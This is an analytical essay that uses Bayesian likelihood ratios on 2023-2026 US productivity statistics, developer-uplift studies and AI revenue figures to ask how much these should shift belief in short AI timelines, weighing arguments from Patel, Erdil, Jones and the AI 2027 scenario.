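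The study did not measure output, although it is often cited as evidence that AI has not raised productivity. Suppose a chatbot makes workers 5% more productive and employers put a fifth of the gain into wages, keeping the rest as profit or lowering prices. Earnings then rise by 1%, which is within the range that Humlum and Vestergaard cannot rule out. Their result excludes a large productivity gain only if wages respond strongly to it within two years.

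Comparing users with non-users also misses any effect AI has on both groups. If chatbots lower the market price of translation, for example, a translator who never uses one may lose as much income as a colleague who does. Humlum and Vestergaard's data also end before coding agents came into wide use, so they mainly describe the first two years of chatbots in offices. One would expect small effects on pay in those years under long timelines, and also under short timelines if AI only later becomes able to do whole jobs. A similar result for workers using agents in 2026 would be harder to reconcile with the early-growth version.

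## How much the productivity record should change beliefs about timelines

US productivity grew at a respectable pace from 2023 to 2026, programmers gained an uncertain amount from AI, and most firms noticed little effect from it. Whether this record should lower belief in short timelines depends on how likely it was under short timelines and under long ones. No forecaster has published those probabilities, so any likelihood ratio depends on judgment, but the arithmetic can show which judgments matter.

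### One year of data

Labor productivity grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). How strongly that figure counts for or against short timelines depends on how much growth each hypothesis predicted. The inputs below are all judgments, some better supported than others.

| Input | Value | Reason for the judgment |
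|---|---|---|
| Growth without AI | 1.5% | The average for 2007 to 2019 |
| Growth under long timelines | 1.6% | Adds 0.1 points, slightly more than Acemoglu's inputs imply |
| Growth under the late-growth version | 1.9% | Adds 0.4 points, the middle case for 2026 from the revenue in *AI 2027* |
| Growth under the early-growth version | 4.5% | Adds 3 points, an invented figure for a boom that people would notice |
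| Noise (standard deviation of yearly growth) | 1.0 point | A round number to start with |
| Share of short-timeline probability on the early-growth version | One fifth | A guess; few written forecasts required a boom by 2026 |

If the noise follows a normal curve, a hypothesis that predicts growth of m has this likelihood ratio against long timelines when growth turns out to be x:

ratio = exp{[(x − 1.6)² − (x − m)²] ÷ 2σ²}

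For the late-growth version, m is 1.9 and the ratio is exp(0.105), or about 1.11. For the early-growth version, m is 4.5 and the ratio is exp(−2.755), or about 0.06. Growth of 2.1% therefore fits the late-growth version slightly better than long timelines and fits the early-growth version very badly. The ratio for short timelines as a whole is the weighted average:

0.8 × 1.11 + 0.2 × 0.06 ≈ 0.90

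A person who started with a 30% belief in short timelines would end with about 28%.

The noise can be measured instead of assumed, using yearly figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2025). Their standard deviation is about 1.25 points for 2008 to 2019, the period that also supplies the 1.5% baseline. Leaving out the years around the financial crisis lowers it to 0.7, and using every year from 1988 to 2024 raises it to 1.45. With a standard deviation of 1.25 points, the two ratios become 1.07 and 0.17, and their weighted average is 0.89. The average hardly changes because more noise weakens both the evidence for the late-growth version and the evidence against the early-growth version.

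### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the noise at 1.25 points unless the row says otherwise.

| Change | Likelihood ratio | A 30% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 28% |
| No weight on the early-growth version | 1.07 | 31% |
| Half the weight on the early-growth version | 0.62 | 21% |
| Four fifths of the weight on it | 0.35 | 13% |
| All of the weight on it | 0.17 | 7% |
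| Noise of 0.7 points | 0.99 | 30% |
| Noise of 1.8 points | 0.91 | 28% |
| Early-growth version predicts 3% | 1.02 | 30% |
| Early-growth version predicts 8% | 0.86 | 27% |
| Late-growth version predicts the same 1.6% as long timelines | 0.83 | 26% |
| Long timelines predict 2.0% | 0.82 | 26% |
| Growth without AI would have been 2.2% | 0.76 | 25% |
| Observed growth is 2.4% | 0.97 | 29% |

The probability given to the early-growth version of short timelines matters far more than anything else. Even if the data ruled that version out completely, short timelines could lose only that share of their probability. If the share is one fifth, the ratio can't fall below 0.86, whatever growth the version predicts. Disagreements about how much the productivity record counts are therefore mostly about whether growth should have risen years before transformative AI.

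If growth would have returned to its long-run average of 2.2% without AI, then growth of 2.1% implies that AI added nothing, and the late-growth version loses its small advantage.

People with long timelines may also have expected productivity growth above 1.6%. Fortune (2026) reports a St. Louis Fed estimate that generative AI raised productivity by 1.1% between 2022 and late 2024, or about half a point a year. An economist could accept that estimate and still expect transformative AI to be decades away, so the table includes a row with 2.0%.

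The observed productivity figure may also still change. Three weeks after the productivity release, the Commerce Department raised its estimate of annualized third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3% (RTTNews, *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3*, 2026). If all the extra output came from nonfarm businesses and hours stayed the same, productivity growth over the year would rise from 2.1% to about 2.4%, which would be enough to undo most of the fall in belief.

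### Four years of data

Averaging over several years reduces the noise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) gives productivity growth of 2.1% for 2023, 2.9% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025. If the latest figure, 2.1%, stands in for 2026, the four-year average is 2.35%. Averaging four years halves the standard deviation, from 1.25 to about 0.6 points.

The hypotheses now need predictions for the earlier years too. Suppose that AI's contribution doubled every year until it reached the 2026 value in the first table. Under the early-growth version, AI would have added about 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 3 percentage points to growth in successive years. Average growth over those four years would be about 1.55% under long timelines, 1.7% under the late-growth version and 2.9% under the early-growth version.

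| Growth without AI | Ratio from the average alone | Ratio from each year's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.35 (30% becomes 37%) | 1.05 (30% becomes 31%) |
| 2.2% | 0.84 (30% becomes 26%) | 0.77 (30% becomes 25%) |

With a 1.5% baseline, the four-year average is evidence *for* short timelines, because growth was well above the baseline and AI is the only factor in the calculation that could have raised it. In the real economy, other factors could have raised it too, including slow hiring and heavy investment. A Kansas City Fed analysis found that the recent pickup was "not yet broad-based" and that a small set of industries accounted for most of it.

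The average also discards the order of the years. Under the early-growth version, growth should have risen every year, with by far the largest rise in 2026, but it peaked in 2024. Using each year's figure separately lowers the ratio for the early-growth version from about 1.5 to 0.3 and returns the ratio for short timelines as a whole to about 1.

Changing the starting date can move the result in either direction. In *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, Batten measured growth of 2.7% a year from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, which would favor short timelines even more than 2.35% does. But output often grows much faster than employment without AI. The gap has been at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

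Averaging over more years removes noise that differs from year to year, but not the error from a wrong baseline, which is the same every year. The year-by-year figures are therefore more useful than the average, and they support a ratio between about 0.75 and 1.05 for someone who gave the early-growth version a probability of one fifth.

### Checking the answer against the chance of a boom

Another way to estimate the ratio is to start with the probability of a productivity boom. Suppose that in 2022 the probability of a boom by 2026 was 10% under short timelines and 1% under long ones. The probability of no boom was then 90% under short timelines and 99% under long ones, so the ratio is 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91.

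These numbers are judgments too, but they can be checked for consistency. Bayes' rule implies that a person can't expect evidence to move their belief in a particular direction. The average of the beliefs they might end up with, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal the belief they started with. People who write about forecasting call this conservation of expected evidence.

| Outcome by 2026 | Probability beforehand | Belief in short timelines afterwards |
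|---|---|---|
| Boom | 3.7% | 81% |
| No boom | 96.3% | 28% |
| Weighted average | | 30% |

A productivity boom would have been a large surprise and would have raised the belief in short timelines by 51 points. Its absence was almost certain, so it lowers the belief by only two. Someone who would have treated a boom as strong evidence for short timelines therefore has to count ordinary growth as evidence against them, but only weak evidence.

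The same test applies to people who think ordinary growth should have a big effect. To lower their probability of short timelines from 30% to 15%, they would need a likelihood ratio of about 0.41. If they gave a boom a 1% chance under long timelines, they must have given it about 59% under short ones. Some people who expected a gradual takeoff may have held that view in 2022, but anyone who didn't would be lowering their estimate too far.

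In the first calculation, with noise of 1.25 percentage points, the probability of growth above 4% was about 17% under short timelines and 3% under long ones. Growth did not exceed 4%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.86 for short timelines relative to long ones, so the two methods roughly agree.

### Evidence from software developers

Short-timeline forecasts depend more on AI speeding up its own development than on national productivity, so studies of developers need a separate ratio. These probabilities are also judgments, about how much AI would be speeding up programming by the spring of 2026.

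| Speed-up | Short timelines | Long timelines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a slowdown | 10% | 25% | 0.4 |
| Up to 1.5x | 55% | 60% | 0.92 |
| More than 1.5x | 35% | 15% | 2.3 |

The middle row, with a ratio of about 0.92, fits the better studies best, but those studies can't exclude a larger gain. Suppose that, compared with no speed-up, their results are five times as likely if the middle row is true and three times as likely if the last row is true. Weighting the rows accordingly gives a ratio of 1.05, so the evidence from developers barely favors either hypothesis.

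In METR's first trial, AI slowed programmers down. Someone who took that result in 2025 as proof of the first row would have used a likelihood ratio of 0.4 and lowered their probability from 30% to 15%. Within a year, they would have had to reverse most of that change.

Programming speed is also only a proxy for the speed of AI research, which is what matters. The AI Futures Project gave *AI 2027* its lowest grade on this measure, scoring the pace of progress in uplift at 17%. One of the scenario's authors explained on the blog Second Thoughts that nobody can observe uplift directly, so the grade rests on an educated guess. Most of the shortfall comes from the group's lower estimate for early 2025. That estimate is still a reason to expect transformative AI somewhat later, but it isn't evidence that progress stalled.

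Multiplying the ratio for productivity by the ratio for developers is correct only if, once we know which hypothesis is true, one result tells us nothing about the other. This condition fails for short timelines, because under the early-growth version both productivity growth and developer uplift should have been high.

Suppose a speed-up of up to 1.5x had a probability of 20% under the early-growth version, 64% under the late-growth version and 60% under long timelines. With one fifth of the weight on early growth, the average for short timelines is about 55%, as in the table. Multiplying 0.89 by 0.92 gives 0.82. The correct method multiplies the two ratios within each version and only then takes the average:

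0.2 × (0.17 × 0.33) + 0.8 × (1.07 × 1.07) ≈ 0.92

Simple multiplication would lower a 30% belief in short timelines to 26%, while the correct calculation lowers it to 28%. The productivity data had already cut the early-growth version's share of short timelines from 20% to about 4%, so the modest uplift, which also counts against that version, had little further effect.

### The case for a much lower ratio

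*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), makes the most direct case that weak economic effects are serious evidence against short timelines. Patel calls the usual explanation, that new technology takes a long time to spread, "cope". He argues that an AI that really worked like a person would spread faster than new employees do. It could read a company's messages and files within minutes and share what it learned with every copy of itself. Employers risk choosing badly when they hire a stranger, but they could start another copy of an AI that had already done the job well.

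Patel quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy immediately. AGI should be able to do whatever they do. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so Patel thinks companies would spend trillions on AI that could replace them. Companies spend far less, and he concludes that the models lack the necessary abilities.

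Patel thinks the most important ability models lack is learning on the job. AI companies pay for special training environments that teach models to use a browser or build a spreadsheet. He argues that this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills by themselves. He gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do this. But a company can't build a new training process for every small task in every laboratory, and people can learn such tasks without one.

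Patel had made a similar claim in a June 2025 essay, where he wrote that managers at large companies found it hard to get humanlike work out of AI, rather than being too "stodgy" to use it.

If he is right that useful AI spreads quickly, gradual progress toward transformative AI should produce gradual growth. The early-growth version would then have most of the probability of short timelines. If it has four fifths, the ratio is 0.35 and a 30% belief in short timelines falls to 13%. This is the strongest argument for a low ratio because it is an objection to the judgment on which the whole calculation depends.

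However, the argument about immigrants concerns AGI, and the companies in the 2023 to 2026 data had much weaker AI. As Aschenbrenner argued, weak AI could spread slowly and AGI quickly, which fits the late-growth version. Patel also expects something similar, writing that when models match the best people "their impact might be quite explosive".

His forecast does contain a better reason to expect gradual growth. He thinks AI companies will make early progress on continual learning (learning from experience after training) and then need another five to ten years to reach the human level. Their revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before it reached trillions. Someone who finds this convincing might put half of the short-timeline probability on early growth, which gives a ratio of 0.62. But he bases the five to ten years on how hard he thinks the research is, not on productivity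 statistics.

His revenue comparison also overstates the gap. He says AGI would earn 10,000 times as much as AI companies do. A survey analysis by Epoch AI puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $30.4 billion at the end of 2025. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion, the gap is about 1,000-fold. That is still very large, but it was closing quickly, because the three companies' revenue had grown about 4.8-fold in a year.

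The survey, by the newsletter publisher AI Digest, had asked 421 people to forecast this figure, and their median answer was $16 billion. Half of them expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Patel argues that AI becomes more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI finds support for this in the survey as a whole but treats revenue, one measure of usefulness, as a possible counterexample because it exceeded both groups' forecasts.

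In Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil draws the opposite conclusion from revenue. He expects revenue growth to slow by about 30% with each doubling. Suppose the industry earns $100 billion a year, its last doubling took six months, and revenue must double eight more times, to about $25 trillion, before AI replaces most cognitive work.

| Fall in the growth rate per doubling | Time for eight doublings |
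|---|---|
| None | 4 years |
| 15% | 9 years |
| 30% | 27 years |

Erdil says that allowing for any slowdown leads to timelines of several decades. From this starting point, a 15% slowdown leads to nine years, so the timeline depends heavily on the size of the slowdown. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* places the burden of proof on people who expect a dramatic slowdown and calls revenue growth arguably the most direct evidence that AI will be a large part of the economy within a decade. Neither side has enough years of data to establish the trend. But if commercial value is the right test, the 2025 figures made short timelines a little more likely, while national productivity data provided almost no evidence either way.

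Other replies explain why growth could stay weak even if AI is capable. In *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, the economist Eli Dourado recalls watching a jerky clip over dial-up and deciding that online video would never work. He was wrong about the technology, but he would have been right to say that it would not contribute meaningfully to economic growth. A commentator who shared the essay concluded from it that laws, regulation and social habits hold back productivity in several of the largest industries, so better technology alone won't raise it much.

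The economist Charles Jones reaches a related conclusion from the idea of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost because a rubber seal became brittle in the cold, even though the other parts worked. If production similarly depends on every step, AI can transform most steps while the remaining ones still limit output.

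The history of personal computers also suggests that AI's productivity gains could be delayed. Goldman Sachs economist Peng found that personal computers slightly lowered productivity for their first four years and brought statistically significant gains only after eight (Fortune, 2026). Counting from ChatGPT's release, those periods end in late 2026 and late 2030. If AI follows the same schedule, the statistics would show no clear gain before the deadline for short timelines, whether or not transformative AI was about to arrive.

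These arguments make a null result more likely under both hypotheses and bring the likelihood ratio closer to 1. They are less helpful to people who expect explosive economic growth soon after AGI, because regulation and weak links would slow that growth too.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to Patel's June essay, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that AI capabilities, their spread through the economy, or both will grow exponentially, with very uneven effects at first. If AI added 0.4 percentage points to growth in 2026 and its contribution doubled every year, it would add 0.8 points in 2027, 1.6 in 2028, 3.2 in 2029 and 6.4 in 2030. The first two of these would be hard to see in the data, but the last would be a historic boom.

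### Weights chosen after the fact

The one-fifth weight on early growth is convenient for people with short timelines, because it makes ordinary growth only weak evidence against their view. They might have chosen a higher weight before they saw the data. If supporters adjust a hypothesis after every disappointing result, it can never lose much probability.

Kokotajlo published his essay on the late-growth view on 29 December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT, so the view is not an excuse invented afterwards. But the early date shows only that somebody held it. Christiano expected growth to rise earlier, and many people found him persuasive, so giving the late-growth view a weight of one half would have been reasonable at the time.

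Someone who gave the early-growth version a weight of one half within their belief in short timelines should use the ratio of 0.62, which lowers that belief from 30% to 21%. The data also reduce the weight to about 14%. It would be a mistake to combine this new weight with the old 30%, because that would give a ratio of 0.94 and a belief of 29%, leaving out nearly all of the warranted change.

Redefining terms can have the same effect. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a forum post written after ChatGPT appeared, proposes that slow takeoff no longer be defined by economic growth. The proposal is sensible, since strong AI tools could exist for years without making everyone rich, particularly if governments block their use in housing or medicine. But people who used the old definition to predict early growth should count that prediction as a miss before they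 adopt a new definition.

Economists who expect long timelines can protect their view from evidence in the same way. If they would have explained a productivity boom as a return to trend or the result of investment, they can't count the lack of one as full support for their view.

### What known capabilities already tell us

By late 2026 anyone following AI knew that it programmed well, made mistakes in long tasks and could not take over most jobs. People who had already adjusted their timelines for these facts risk counting them twice if they adjust again for the productivity figures. The figures make early growth look unlikely partly because AI could not yet do enough of the work.

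For example, a person might have first given the early-growth version a probability of one fifth, then lowered it to one twentieth after seeing what current models could do. Growth of 2.1% then gives a ratio of 1.02, which barely changes their belief.

In the AI Digest's survey, the median forecaster was close on most benchmarks for AI research skills, but Epoch AI warns that the tasks in one of them, RE-Bench, are very "clean", with quick feedback and little of the complexity of real projects. Economic data can show whether skill at such tasks is useful outside a test. People whose short timelines rest mainly on benchmark trends therefore have more to learn from productivity data than people who already follow sales and adoption.

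The same survey suggests that even a single year of capability progress was weak evidence about timelines. People who expected machines to outperform all workers before 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than people who expected this later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

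Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* gives a smaller example. Two Epoch researchers with access to the same evidence differed by factors of two or three on when the most important milestones would arrive. One milestone they discussed was sustained GDP growth of at least 5%.

### The calculation for 2027

The data for 2027 will test *AI 2027* much more directly, since its job figures for October imply productivity growth of 4% to 7% that year. The calculation below starts from a 28% probability of short timelines and a 4% weight on early growth, roughly what remained after the 2026 data. It gives 10% of the short-timeline probability to the scenario's original schedule, because the scenario's forecasters have since moved to later dates. All of these inputs are judgments, as is the assumed growth of 1.7% under long timelines.

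| Version of short timelines | Weight | Predicted growth in 2027 | Ratio if growth is 2.1% | Ratio if growth is 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* on its original schedule | 10% | 5.5% | 0.03 | About 100 |
| Late growth with a later date | 86% | 2.3% | 1.04 | 3.8 |
| Early growth | 4% | 7.5% | Below 0.001 | 28 |
| All short timelines | 100% | – | 0.90 | About 15 |

Another year of 2.1% growth would lower the probability assigned to short timelines from 28% to about 26%, but it would almost rule out *AI 2027*'s original schedule. Someone who considered only that schedule and long timelines, and who gave the schedule a 30% probability, would lower that probability to about 1%.

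The estimate that productivity growth of 5.5% would raise the belief in short timelines to about 85% is too high, because it assumes a normal curve, which makes such years look rarer than they are. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics series, growth exceeded 4% in four of the 37 years from 1988 to 2024, including 5.5% in 2020, the year of the pandemic lockdowns. A jump in 2027 would be strong evidence of AI only if output also rose quickly and the gains were largest in work that AI had taken over.

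Other evidence would probably settle the matter before the productivity statistics could. According to the summary in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025), the scenario forecasts that superhuman coders will make AI research five times as fast, and that superhuman researchers will then make it 25 times as fast. AI companies would notice this well before early 2028, when BLS would publish its first figures for the end of 2027.

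Lunt predicts that by the end of 2027, AI will not outperform most programmers or AI researchers or substantially speed up software projects, and that it will have taken many jobs in only a few fields. He also believes that AI makes him less than 25% more productive as a programmer. Several of his predictions concern steps that must happen in the *AI 2027* scenario before growth can rise, and people can check them without waiting for national statistics.
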